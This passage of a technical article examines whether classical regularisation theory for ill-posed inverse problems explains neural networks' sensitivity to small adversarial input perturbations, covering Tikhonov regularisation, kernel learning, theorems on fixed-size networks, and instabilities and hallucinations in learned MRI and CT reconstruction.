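# Regularisation for sensitivity of neural networks to small input perturbations

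## What do sensitivity and ill-posedness mean?

Regularisation is a family of mathematical methods that make the solution of a problem less sensitive to errors in its data but introduce some bias. Mathematicians developed it for inverse problems, in which one recovers a cause from a measured effect, such as an image of an organ from a scanner's readings. Without regularisation, small errors in the readings can ruin the image.

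Neural networks have a weakness that looks similar to ill-posedness. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure fits to examples. A trained network can change its output completely when its input changes by an amount no person would notice. Researchers have tried to remove this sensitivity with penalties and constraints that closely resemble the older methods for regularising ill-posed problems. Similar methods do not establish that the two instabilities are the same, and comparing them requires an exact definition of each.

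### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel. It computes a score for each possible class ("dog", "lorry" and so on), and its label is the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model's output wrong. For example, a changed photograph of a dog may look untouched to a person, but the network labels it as a lorry.

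The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of such inputs to two groups working independently. In 2013, Battista Biggio, who also co-wrote the tutorial, showed with colleagues that an attacker could evade neural networks and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) by solving a minimisation problem to find the change to the input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named such inputs adversarial examples. Images they had made to fool one network were also difficult for networks with a different number of layers and for networks trained on different pictures, so the fragility is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

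Brau and colleagues point out that such inputs take little computation to find, but random disturbances of the same small size rarely produce them. A network can therefore perform well under ordinary noise and still fail under a deliberately chosen change.

### Measuring a change and its effect

Let x + δ be the changed input. Researchers usually measure the size of δ with one of two standard norms, both defined for general vectors in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026). The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = (δ₁² + δ₂² + …)^½. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The two norms can give very different sizes for the same δ. For example, each image in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Shifting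 all of them by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55. Shifting just one of them by 0.55 gives the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm 55 times as large. The perturbation budget ε, the largest allowed size of δ, therefore means little unless the norm is stated.

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the scores favour the wrong class. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using the derivative of the loss with respect to them. The input gradient is the derivative of the loss, or of a score, with respect to the input x, with the weights held fixed. The input gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value, so an attacker who can compute it knows whether to raise or lower each pixel to increase the loss. Adversarial training uses inputs perturbed to make the loss as large as possible within a budget ε. Its objective is to find weights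 θ that minimise the average over the training examples of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ), where δ is the perturbation and y is the correct class.

The input gradient describes one point. A global measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs. A function F has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

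Szegedy and colleagues already used this idea to explain their findings, treating the network as a chain of operators, one per layer, each with its own bound. The bounds multiply along the chain, so ten layers that can each double a distance can together magnify it by up to 1,024. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant in the ℓ2 norm is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which it stretches any vector. Most of the simple nonlinear functions between such layers have a constant of 1. The bounds for trained image networks were very large.

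This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. A large product cannot establish fragility, because the product is only an upper limit. A network reaches that limit only if the direction that each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Brau and colleagues call the product overly pessimistic as an estimate.

### Why the distance to the boundary matters

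When researchers call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that its score function is Lipschitz. The label itself cannot be Lipschitz unless the classifier gives every input the same label, because every Lipschitz function is continuous and a label that changes must jump. For example, if one continuously fades a picture of a dog into a picture of a lorry, the label must switch from "dog" to "lorry" somewhere along the way. The set of inputs where such a switch occurs is the decision boundary.

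Every useful classifier has a decision boundary, so an arbitrarily small change can flip its output for inputs right beside that boundary. This needs no explanation or remedy. Surprisingly, ordinary photographs, which a person would classify without hesitation, also lie very close to the boundaries of trained networks.

A high score for the predicted class does not protect the label from small changes to the input. The margin is the difference between the scores of the top class and the runner-up, and the label changes where the margin reaches zero. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of ResNet-56, a standard image network with 56 layers, around a CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin was 10.2 at the photograph and fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of that length spread evenly over the image moves each value by about 0.0013, a third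 of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

The Lipschitz constant alone does not determine the distance from an input x to the decision boundary either, and no perturbation shorter than this distance can change the label. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 also multiplies its margin and its Lipschitz constant by 100, but leaves every label and the boundary unchanged. Only the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant carries information about the distance, and when the constant is known, this ratio can be used to guarantee a minimum distance.

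Computing the distance exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, so researchers report one of two substitutes. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. It depends on the attack, since a stronger one may find errors that a weaker one missed, and many published defences withstood the attacks available at the time but later failed against better-tuned ones. To keep results comparable, many researchers use RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a fixed suite of attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a proof that no change within the budget alters the answer. It counts only correct answers because a model's wrong answers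 can also be proved stable. The share of inputs that the model would classify correctly under every allowed change lies between certified accuracy and robust accuracy.

### Ill-posed and ill-conditioned problems

The older theory starts from an equation Au = g, where u is the unknown, such as the density of tissue at each point of a patient's body, g is the measurement, and A is the known process that turns u into g. Computing g from u is called the forward problem, and recovering u from g is called the inverse problem. The measurement always contains some noise.

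The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out in 1902 what it takes for a problem to be well-posed. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, state his conditions as follows:

1. a solution exists for every possible measurement;
2. the solution is unique;
3. the solution changes continuously with the measurement.

A problem that fails any one of these conditions is ill-posed. Tomography and the search for underground minerals both turned out to be ill-posed. Before that, according to *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025), the literature had long ignored ill-posed problems as physically irrelevant, because researchers believed that a suitable measurement setup would always make them well-posed.

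The first condition fails easily when there are more measurements than unknowns, because noise can push the data to values that no u would produce, a case that *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) uses as its opening example. If two scales read 5.0 and 5.1 kilograms for the same parcel, for instance, no single weight matches both readings. The second condition fails when there are too few measurements. For example, the sum of two numbers does not determine the numbers. The usual repair for both failures is to take the u that comes closest to matching the data and, if several come equally close, the smallest of them.

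No such choice fixes a failure of the third condition, as differentiation shows. Suppose a measured curve contains a small ripple, d·sin(2πkt), of height d. The ripple adds an error of 2πkd·cos(2πkt) to the curve's slope, and the height of this error grows with the frequency k. A ripple one thousandth of a unit high that repeats a thousand times per unit of t causes an error of up to about 6.3 in the slope. As k increases, the error grows without limit, even though the ripple's height stays the same.

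A computer, however, stores the curve as a finite number N of points. A linear map between finite lists of numbers is always continuous, so the third condition holds and the problem is no longer ill-posed. It is instead ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data can cause much larger errors in the solution. For differentiation on N evenly spaced points, Bednarski and Roith show that the worst magnification exceeds N − 1, so a finer grid makes the instability worse even though it should give a better answer. Melnyk and Neumayer observe that choosing a grid is already a mild form of regularisation, and that studying the infinite problem is useful for predicting what will happen as the grid becomes finer.

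The usual measure of ill-conditioning is the condition number, the largest singular value of A divided by the smallest. The relative error in the solution can be up to the relative error in the data times the condition number.

A trained network produces exactly one set of scores for every input, so it meets Hadamard's first two conditions. Its scores also meet the third, continuity, because a feed-forward network of standard layers (other than attention layers, which language models use) has a finite Lipschitz constant, even if nobody knows its value. Only the predicted label is discontinuous, and only at the decision boundary. Running a trained network is therefore at worst ill-conditioned. Learning the network from examples is a separate problem, and Hadamard's conditions may apply differently to it.

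### Tikhonov regularisation

Arguably the best-known remedy for ill-posed problems bears the name of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. Plain inversion looks for a u that reproduces the data. Tikhonov regularisation minimises

‖Au − g‖² + λ‖u‖²

and so charges a price for large solutions, with a positive number λ that sets how high the price is. The minimiser is unique. De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues, in *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem*, whose larger aim is to treat learning in the same terms, write it as

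u_λ = (A∗A + λI)⁻¹A∗g,

where A∗ is the adjoint of A (for a matrix of real numbers, its transpose) and I is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. If A has an inverse, setting λ to zero gives back plain inversion.

A matrix stretches or shrinks its input by separate factors along a set of perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values σ. Inverting the matrix divides by each σ, so noise in the data along a direction with a small σ is amplified by a factor of 1/σ. Tikhonov's formula replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), which is almost the same when σ² is much larger than λ and far smaller when σ² is much smaller than λ.

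In a two-component system with singular values 1 and 0.01, the true solution u = (1, 1) gives the noiseless measurement (1, 0.01), so the second component has little effect on the data. If noise of 0.1 raises the second measurement to 0.11, plain inversion multiplies it by 100 and returns 11 instead of 1. The same noise in the first would cause an error of only 0.1, so someone choosing the noise to maximise the error would put all of it in the second measurement.

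With λ = 0.01, the factor for the second component is 0.01/(0.0001 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The noise now contributes about 0.1 to the answer instead of 10. But the formula applies the same factor to the true signal in the data, which shrinks to 0.99 times 0.01, or about 0.0099, so about 99% of the true second component is lost. The first component keeps 99% of its value.

| λ | Magnification of noise in the second component | Share of the true second component kept | Share of the true first component kept |
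|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 50% | 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 9.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99% | 99.0% |

The second and third columns of the table decrease together because the method cannot distinguish signal from noise within a single direction and shrinks both alike. But it treats the two directions differently, suppressing the one where noise would swamp the answer and barely changing the other.

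Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the noise. With noise of 0.1, regularisation reduces the error in the second component from 10 to about 0.9. With noise of 0.001, plain inversion gives a tolerable 1.1, while the regularised solution of about 0.01 is much worse. Bednarski and Roith show that when the noise and the unknown are both normally distributed, the most probable solution is Tikhonov's, with λ equal to the variance of the noise divided by the expected variance of the unknown. A λ of 0.01 therefore suits noise about a tenth as large as the quantities being recovered.

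The factor σ/(σ² + λ) is at most 1/(2√λ) for every σ. For λ = 0.01 this bound is 5, even for a system with a million singular values reaching down to zero. In neural network terms, it bounds the Lipschitz constant of the map from data to solution. Burger (2021), in *Variational Regularization in Inverse Problems and Machine Learning*, describes regularisation in general as replacing an ill-posed problem with a family of well-posed ones, which in most cases satisfy a Lipschitz inequality of this form, with a constant that depends on λ.

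The theory also requires the regularised solutions to converge to the true solution as the noise goes to zero. λ should therefore go to zero too, but slowly enough that the noise divided by √λ also goes to zero. Choosing λ this way requires knowing the noise level. By a theorem of Bakushinskii, included in Bednarski and Roith's notes, no rule that sets λ from the noisy data alone can converge in every case unless the problem was already stable. Similarly, a designer who wants a stable network has to choose a perturbation budget before training.

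## Is learning a classifier an ill-posed problem, and does that explain its sensitivity?

A trained network is at worst ill-conditioned, but training has to recover a whole function from a finite list of examples, which looks much more like an inverse problem. The strongest form of the classical explanation of adversarial examples is that learning from examples is ill-posed in Hadamard's sense, that ordinary training regularises too little, and that adversarial examples are the resulting instability.

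The use of regularisation in learning predates the discovery of adversarial examples. Rosasco, De Vito and Verri, in *Spectral Methods for Regularization in Learning Theory*, trace it to Tomaso Poggio and Federico Girosi, who proposed regularisation networks in the early 1990s. Such a network is found by fitting the examples with an added penalty on functions that are not smooth. At that stage the link to inverse problems was mainly a similarity between algorithms. In 2005 De Vito and colleagues established an exact correspondence for one kind of learning.

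### Learning as an inverse problem

Suppose an unknown probability distribution generates pairs of an input x and a number y. For a classifier with two classes, y can be +1 for "dog" and −1 for "lorry". The best prediction of y under squared error is its average for the given x, called the regression function g(x). If a blurred photograph shows a dog with probability 0.9, then g(x) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the sign of g gives the likelier label. The expected squared error of any other function f exceeds that of g by exactly the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over the inputs, so learning means finding a function that is close to g on average.

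De Vito and colleagues look for f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), here written H. Such a space starts from a kernel K(x, t), a function that scores how similar two inputs are. It contains all weighted sums of the functions K(·, t), together with their limits. It also has its own norm, ‖f‖_H, which for common kernels is large when f is steep or wiggly. For inputs between 0 and 1 and the kernel e^(−|x−t|), for example,

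‖f‖_H² = ½ ∫ (f² + f′²) dx + ½ (f(0)² + f(1)²),

which is close to a Tikhonov penalty on the function and its slope.

The square-integrable functions form a larger space, L², whose norm is the root-mean-square value of a function over the inputs. Every function in H also belongs to L². The operator A takes a function in H and returns the same function as a member of L². It leaves every value as it was and changes only the norm that measures the function's size. Finding the ideal f then means solving

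Af = g.

The operator leaves a function's values unchanged, but its inverse is unstable. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over [0,1] and we add the ripple 0.01·sin(2000πx) to g. The data change by 0.01/√2, or about 0.007, in the L² norm. The solution changes by about 31 in the norm of H with the kernel above, more than 4,000 times as much. Raising the ripple's frequency without changing its height makes the change in the solution arbitrarily large, while the change in the data stays at about 0.007, so Hadamard's third condition fails. The first condition can also fail, because no function in this H equals a g that jumps from −1 to +1. Uniqueness holds under the paper's assumptions.

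A learner knows neither g nor the distribution of inputs. It has n examples, so it can compare f with the labels y₁, …, yₙ only at the inputs x₁, …, xₙ. De Vito and colleagues treat this as a noisy version of the same equation, A_n f = y, where A_n is the sampling operator that turns f into the list f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). Both sides contain errors. The labels scatter around g, and A_n is an imperfect substitute for A. Regularised least squares, a standard learning method, minimises

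(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖_H².

With norms that average over the examples, this is Tikhonov's functional, ‖A_n f − y‖² + λ‖f‖_H², and its minimiser is (A_n∗A_n + λI)⁻¹A_n∗y.

| Inverse problem | Learning from examples |
|---|---|
| Unknown u | Function f in H |
| Exact data g | Regression function g |
| Known process A | Inclusion of H in L² |
| Noisy data | Labels of the n examples |
| Inexact knowledge of A | Values of f at the n inputs only |
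| Tikhonov regularisation | Regularised least squares |

The correspondence extends to the choice of λ, which should again go to zero, but not too fast. With high probability, the errors in the two sides of the equation shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so collecting more examples has the same effect as reducing the noise. De Vito and colleagues prove that the expected error converges to the lowest that H allows if λ goes to zero more slowly than 1/√n.

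Tikhonov's method suppresses the components with small singular values, which for common kernels are the rapid ripples. Rosasco and colleagues therefore describe it as a low-pass filter. With λ = 0.0001, the filter would keep about 0.05% of the ripple above.

This strongly supports the claim that learning is ill-posed, but only for squared error and function spaces with a kernel. De Vito and colleagues point out that other losses lead to nonlinear ill-posed problems, whose theory is much less developed. Most image classifiers are networks trained with another loss, so the exact correspondence does not extend to them.

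### When many functions fit the examples

For deep networks, people often use "ill-posed" in a looser sense. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, observe that a sufficiently flexible set of functions contains many with very small training loss. Some of these predict new data well and others do not, and the training loss alone cannot distinguish them. This is a failure of Hadamard's second condition, uniqueness. As a remedy, they use a family of penalties on the gradient with respect to the input, following the classical approach of adding a preference for smooth solutions.

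Learning a classifier from examples clearly has no unique solution, but this only partly explains the classifier's sensitivity. If both gentle and steep functions fit the examples, training may find a steep one. To explain why it would, one would also have to show that ordinary training tends to select steep functions.

A condition closer to Hadamard's third also fails for networks. *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems* (2020) proves that, for squared error and networks of any depth, the best fit can be non-unique and can change abruptly with the training labels. This instability disappears when the network is flexible enough to fit every possible list of labels exactly. Many modern image networks are that flexible but still have adversarial examples, so removing this instability in training evidently does not remove sensitivity to the input.

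### Changes to the training set and changes to the input

The classical theory describes how much the learned function changes when the training data change. An adversarial example changes the input but not the training data or the learned function. Rosasco and colleagues state that stability in learning concerns the random sampling of the data. In Burger's more general formulation, the exact data are the true probability distribution, the noisy data are the sample, and the noise level is a distance between the two. This formulation does not include perturbations of a test image.

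Either kind of stability can exist without the other. A learning rule that ignores the examples and always returns sin(2000πx) is unaffected by changes to the training set, yet moving x by 0.0005 can change the output from +1 to −1. Another rule returns the constant +1 if most training labels are +1, and the constant −1 otherwise. When the labels are almost evenly split, changing a single label can reverse the answer for every input. But both functions are constant, so neither has adversarial examples in the sense of small input changes that alter the output.

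Hadamard's strict notion of ill-posedness applies only to the map from the training set to the learned function, and that map can be discontinuous. Ill-posed learning therefore does not imply that the trained network is sensitive to its input, so the classical explanation needs a further step connecting the two.

### Average error and slope

That step starts from a difference between the two theories that De Vito and colleagues note. An inverse problem usually requires the error f − g to be small in the norm of H, whereas learning requires only that the residual Af − g be small in L², meaning that the average error is small. This weaker requirement barely constrains the slope of the learned function.

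Suppose a learned f differs from g by the same ripple as before, 0.01·sin(2000πx). The root-mean-square error is about 0.007, which would count as an excellent fit, but the ripple changes the slope of f by as much as 0.01·2000π, or about 63.

This ripple alone could not flip a confident label, since it never moves the score by more than 0.02. Narrow, deep dips can flip one, and a bound on average error cannot exclude them. Suppose the correct score is +1 everywhere on [0,1], and the learned score equals it except in a thousand triangular dips, evenly spaced 0.001 apart, each 0.00000001 wide and reaching down to −1. The root-mean-square error is about 0.004, and the classifier is right on 99.9995% of inputs. But every input lies within 0.0005 of the bottom of a dip, so the robust accuracy is zero at a perturbation budget of 0.0005.

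The norm of H does exclude it. Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, base their work on the inequality

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖_H · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖_H,

where Φ(x) is the function K(·, x) that represents the input x in H. A similar inequality, |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖_H · √K(x, x), limits the size of f itself. The norm therefore bounds both the function and its variation. For a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − t‖²/2s²), the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′) is at most ‖x − x′‖/s, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most ‖f‖_H/s. With the kernel e^(−|x−t|) of the earlier example, the bound on the variation is weaker than a Lipschitz bound, but the error made up of dips still has a norm of almost 900,000.

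The classical theory is relevant to adversarial examples here because the penalty λ‖f‖_H², which makes the learned function stable against changes in the training set, also limits how fast that function can vary with its input. The estimates that De Vito and colleagues use for the average error also give convergence in the norm of H, provided g belongs to H and λ falls more slowly than n^(−1/3). The variation of the learned function would then approach that of g.

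The limit on the slope can still be very loose. For labels of ±1, their estimates imply that ‖f‖_H is at most 1/(2√λ), which is 50 when λ = 0.0001 and 500 when λ = 0.000001. Someone who tunes λ only for average error has no reason to choose a value that keeps the slope small, and at λ = 0 there is no such limit.

Recent theorems show that low average error can coexist with high sensitivity in methods that people study, not only in contrived functions. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) analyses the smallest-norm linear model that exactly fits training data with noisy labels, which is the limit of Tikhonov's method as λ goes to zero. Under suitable conditions, this model's ordinary error is nearly optimal, but its error under attack becomes very large because fitting the noise makes the model steep.

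*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) contains related results for the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of very wide networks in a certain limit. The adversarial error again diverges for solutions that fit noisy data exactly, and it also diverges when training runs for long enough. For another kernel method without a penalty, the adversarial error diverges even though the average error converges to the best possible value. The thousand dips roughly illustrate how this can happen. A function that passes through every wrong label needs a spike at each one. As the examples become denser, the spikes can become narrower, so they add less to the average error while more inputs have a spike nearby.

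In the linear case, the vulnerability comes from noise in the labels. This explanation is doubtful for photographs of dogs and lorries, because nearly all of them are labelled correctly and networks trained on them are still easy to fool.

### What happens when one attacks a kernel machine

Kernel machines, which learn a function in an RKHS, allow a more direct test because the theory applies to them literally. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked several kinds, including kernel ridge regression (another name for regularised least squares). They compared these machines with fully connected networks and with LeNet, a small image network, mostly on small greyscale pictures of clothes, digits and Japanese characters.

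As the perturbation budget grew, the kernel machines generally lost accuracy more slowly than networks with ordinary training, and the gap reached 40 percentage points in some comparisons. On CIFAR-10 the advantage was much smaller. The kernel machines beat fully connected networks by up to 4 points in four of five two-class tasks, but LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines against ℓ2 attacks and better against ℓ∞ attacks. Researchers had tuned these attacks on networks, so the results might overstate the robustness of other models, but a further attack that uses no gradients gave no sign of this for the standard kernel machines.

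The results so far agree with the classical explanation, but the effect of λ does not. If the penalty made these models robust, raising λ should have steadily improved robustness. Yadav and colleagues found that it made little difference except at very large values, where it improved robustness but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. Smoother kernels were less robust, and so were kernels with a longer length scale s, even though increasing s lowers the bound ‖f‖_H/s for a fixed norm. The choice of loss could matter far more than λ. On the Japanese characters, at an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 12.5% accuracy, while kernel logistic regression, which uses the same kernel but the loss common in neural networks, kept 73.4%.

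λ probably matters so little because it shrinks the margin along with the slope. Suppose two training inputs 0.01 apart are labelled +1 and −1, and the kernel is e^(−|x−t|). An exact fit has to fall from +1 to −1 over that distance, an average slope of −200. With λ = 0.05, the two scores become about +0.09 and −0.09, and the average slope about −18. The slope is eleven times gentler, but the decision boundary is still halfway between the two inputs, so an attacker needs the same perturbation as before. If one of the labels is wrong and the surrounding examples contradict it, a large enough λ lets them outweigh it, and the boundary moves. That takes more regularisation than reducing the slope does, and it can also erase fine detail that is correct.

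Bietti and colleagues work with an RKHS that contains convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, with slightly smoothed nonlinear functions. Nobody can compute the exact norm of such a deep network in practice, so they penalise upper or lower bounds on it. Penalising upper bounds limited the networks' complexity but did less for their robustness.

### Networks of a fixed size

A different argument concerns the size of the network, meaning the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove that for certain classification tasks, every network of a given size is either inaccurate or unstable, even though a network of a different size exists that is both accurate and stable. Their networks use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

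In their tasks, the correct label depends only on the first coordinate of the input, x₁, and alternates between 0 and 1 faster and faster as x₁ approaches zero. The second coordinate provides a shortcut, because it is 0 for every example labelled 0 and a tiny number δ for every example labelled 1. A network can therefore ignore x₁, divide the second coordinate by δ and classify every training and test example correctly. An attacker can then reverse the network's answer by changing the second coordinate by δ.

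A network could avoid the shortcut by following x₁, but a small network's output cannot alternate as often as the labels do. Along a straight line, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, with at most (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… pieces if the hidden layers have N₁, N₂, … neurons. Each piece can cross the threshold between the two labels at most once. If the labels alternate much more often than the number of pieces allows, any network of this size must get some of them wrong once the shortcut is gone.

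The theorem holds for any number q and any perturbation size ε. For suitable data distributions, and with enough training and test examples, every network of the given size gives wrong outputs for at least q examples when the same perturbation, smaller than ε, is added to each. This is true however the network was trained. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that for such tasks, adversarial training at a fixed network size can increase stability only by reducing accuracy. The stable and accurate network they construct has to grow with the dataset.

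The construction also shows how an ill-posed training problem and a sensitive network can have the same cause. For any positive δ, some network of the given size fits all the examples, but at δ = 0 none does if there are enough examples. An arbitrarily small change in the training inputs therefore makes the best fit change abruptly, which violates Hadamard's third condition. The network that uses the shortcut has a weight of 1/δ, which magnifies any change to its input, much as dividing by a small singular value does in plain inversion. A penalty on large weights would suppress the shortcut, but in these tasks the network would also lose its accuracy.

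How far this carries over to real networks depends on how many examples count as "enough". The theorem requires at least C·(q(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…)^(3/2), and the conditions in the proof make C at least about 4 million. For a small network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and q = 1, this is about 4 trillion examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. A sharper proof might lower C, but the product (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… grows exponentially with the number of layers, reaching about 10²⁰ for ten layers of 100 neurons. The theorem thus applies when the examples vastly outnumber what the network can represent, and the reverse is true of most image classifiers.

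The stable alternative is also proven stable only over a distance that shrinks with the fourth power of the dataset's size. With a million examples, this distance is below 10⁻⁵⁰, far less than any rounding error in a computer. The theorem does establish that a network can be highly accurate on test data and still extremely sensitive, and that in such a case no training procedure can remove the sensitivity without a larger network. It does not establish whether photographs contain shortcuts of this kind.

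The size of the network need not be the obstacle, however. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) constructs other tasks in which a stable and an unstable network have the same architecture, arbitrarily close weights, and perfect accuracy on the training and test data. The unstable network fails under tiny perturbations on nearly half the data. A training procedure that uses only the labels cannot distinguish the two networks, and a penalty on the size of the weights is nearly the same for both.

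This instability differs from the one observed in image classifiers. In the 2023 construction, the unstable network's decision boundary passes exactly through the vulnerable examples, so almost every small random perturbation of such an example changes its label. Random perturbations of that size rarely change the label of a photograph.

The same fact limits another of the paper's conclusions, that forcing the Lipschitz constant to be small need not help. The proof only scales down the network's score before the final threshold. This shrinks the Lipschitz constant but leaves the vulnerable examples on the boundary, with a margin of zero. A training objective that required a positive margin relative to the Lipschitz constant would rule out the unstable network.

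## What happens when a network itself solves an inverse problem?

Classical regularisation theory applies directly to a network that reconstructs images from measurements. The network's input is the data g of an inverse problem Au = g, and a perturbation of the input is a measurement error, so stability in Hadamard's sense is the same property as insensitivity to small input changes. The theory applies only indirectly to adversarial examples for a classifier, because perturbing a photograph does not change the classifier's training data.

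Medical imaging is the main example. An MRI scanner records Fourier coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern across the whole image. A CT scanner records how strongly the body absorbs X-rays along many lines. To shorten a scan or reduce the radiation, operators often take far fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Many images then fit the same data, and a network learns from pairs of measurements and good images which one to return.

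### How accuracy limits stability

Let R be any reconstruction method, whether a network or not. Suppose two images u and u′ differ by 1 in the ℓ2 norm but their measurements differ by only 0.01. They could be scans of the same brain with and without a small tumour that barely registers in the data. If R recovers both images to within 0.1, the triangle inequality gives

‖R(Au) − R(Au′)‖ ≥ ‖u − u′‖ − ‖R(Au) − u‖ − ‖R(Au′) − u′‖ ≥ 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8.

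R therefore magnifies a distance of 0.01 to at least 0.8, and its Lipschitz constant is at least 80.

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, develop the general argument into a trade-off between accuracy and stability that applies to every reconstruction method, including the classical ones. The kernel here is the set of images whose measurements are all zero, not the similarity function used in kernel machines. If u − u′ lies in the kernel, both images give the same data, so no method can recover both. Otherwise, the closer u − u′ is to the kernel, the larger the Lipschitz constant a method needs to recover both. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, analyse the same trade-off for networks when there are enough measurements but the problem is ill-conditioned.

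The same inequality also means that limiting the Lipschitz constant puts a lower bound on the errors. If the constant is at most 10, the two reconstructions are at most 0.1 apart, so their errors add up to at least 0.9. Tikhonov's method can reach this kind of bound. In the earlier system with singular values 1 and 0.01, setting λ = 0.0001 gives a Lipschitz constant of 50 and keeps half of the second component. If two unknowns differ only in that component, with values −0.5 and 0.5, each reconstruction has an error of 0.25. The errors add up to 0.5, which equals 1 − 50 × 0.01, the smallest sum that any method with this constant can achieve.

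No network can do better on such a pair, but a network can learn which images occur in practice. If nothing like u′ ever occurs, always returning u does not reduce accuracy.

This knowledge can also cause hallucinations, which are realistic but false details, even when the network is stable. Suppose R has a Lipschitz constant of 10 and recovers the image with the tumour, u′, exactly. The reconstruction of the healthy brain then lies within 0.1 of u′, so it also shows a tumour. Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to recover a brain image with two artificial details, a thumb and a Mickey Mouse figure, from 20% of the Fourier coefficients. Given measurements of the same brain without these details, the network still added the mouse but not the thumb.

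Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, prove that a method whose images are realistic and match the data up to the noise can transfer a false detail in this way only if the detail barely changes the measurements. They also compute the greatest possible distance between two realistic images that fit the same measurement. In the worst case, any method that returns a single image has an error of at least half that distance, however much data it was trained on.

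A clinical evaluation of one learned MRI method, which Iagaru and colleagues cite, suggests that false details are common in practice. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. This figure probably overstates the rate of false details, because not every artefact is a hallucination. In two patients, the new artefacts resembled lesions, but other scans of the same patients ruled lesions out.

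### Two tests with opposite conclusions

The trade-off constrains a network only if it is used to recover details that the data barely contain. Two studies from 2020 differ on whether trained networks are unstable in practice.

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six published networks, four for MRI and two for CT. They searched for small changes to the image that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible. For a network called Deep MRI, which reconstructs images from 33% of their Fourier coefficients, almost invisible changes turned a very good reconstruction into an almost unrecognisable one. Smaller changes produced artefacts that a doctor could mistake for anatomy. One such artefact persisted when the researchers added random noise a quarter as large as the perturbation, so a change does not have to match the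 harmful direction exactly to cause the artefact. Two other MRI networks, AUTOMAP and MRI-VN, also failed badly, and a CT network failed more mildly. A classical method reconstructed the images well from the same perturbed data.

The second test added small but clearly visible details, such as letters and playing-card symbols. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all of them, and the MRI network DAGAN blurred them. Deep MRI and AUTOMAP reproduced them well, although both were highly sensitive to tiny perturbations. This pattern is expected from the trade-off, since a network that shows fine details has to respond strongly to small differences in the data. In a third test, three of the networks produced worse images when given more measurements than in training, whereas classical methods normally produce better ones.

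In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) object that Antun and colleagues computed perturbations only against the networks, so the perturbations used to test the classical method might not have been its own worst case. They therefore used the same procedure to attack both the networks and a classical benchmark, total-variation minimisation. This method minimises the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels over all images that fit the data to within the noise η, and it is provably stable under suitable conditions.

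For each method, they looked for the measurement error e that maximises

‖R(Au + e) − u‖₂ subject to ‖e‖₂ ≤ η.

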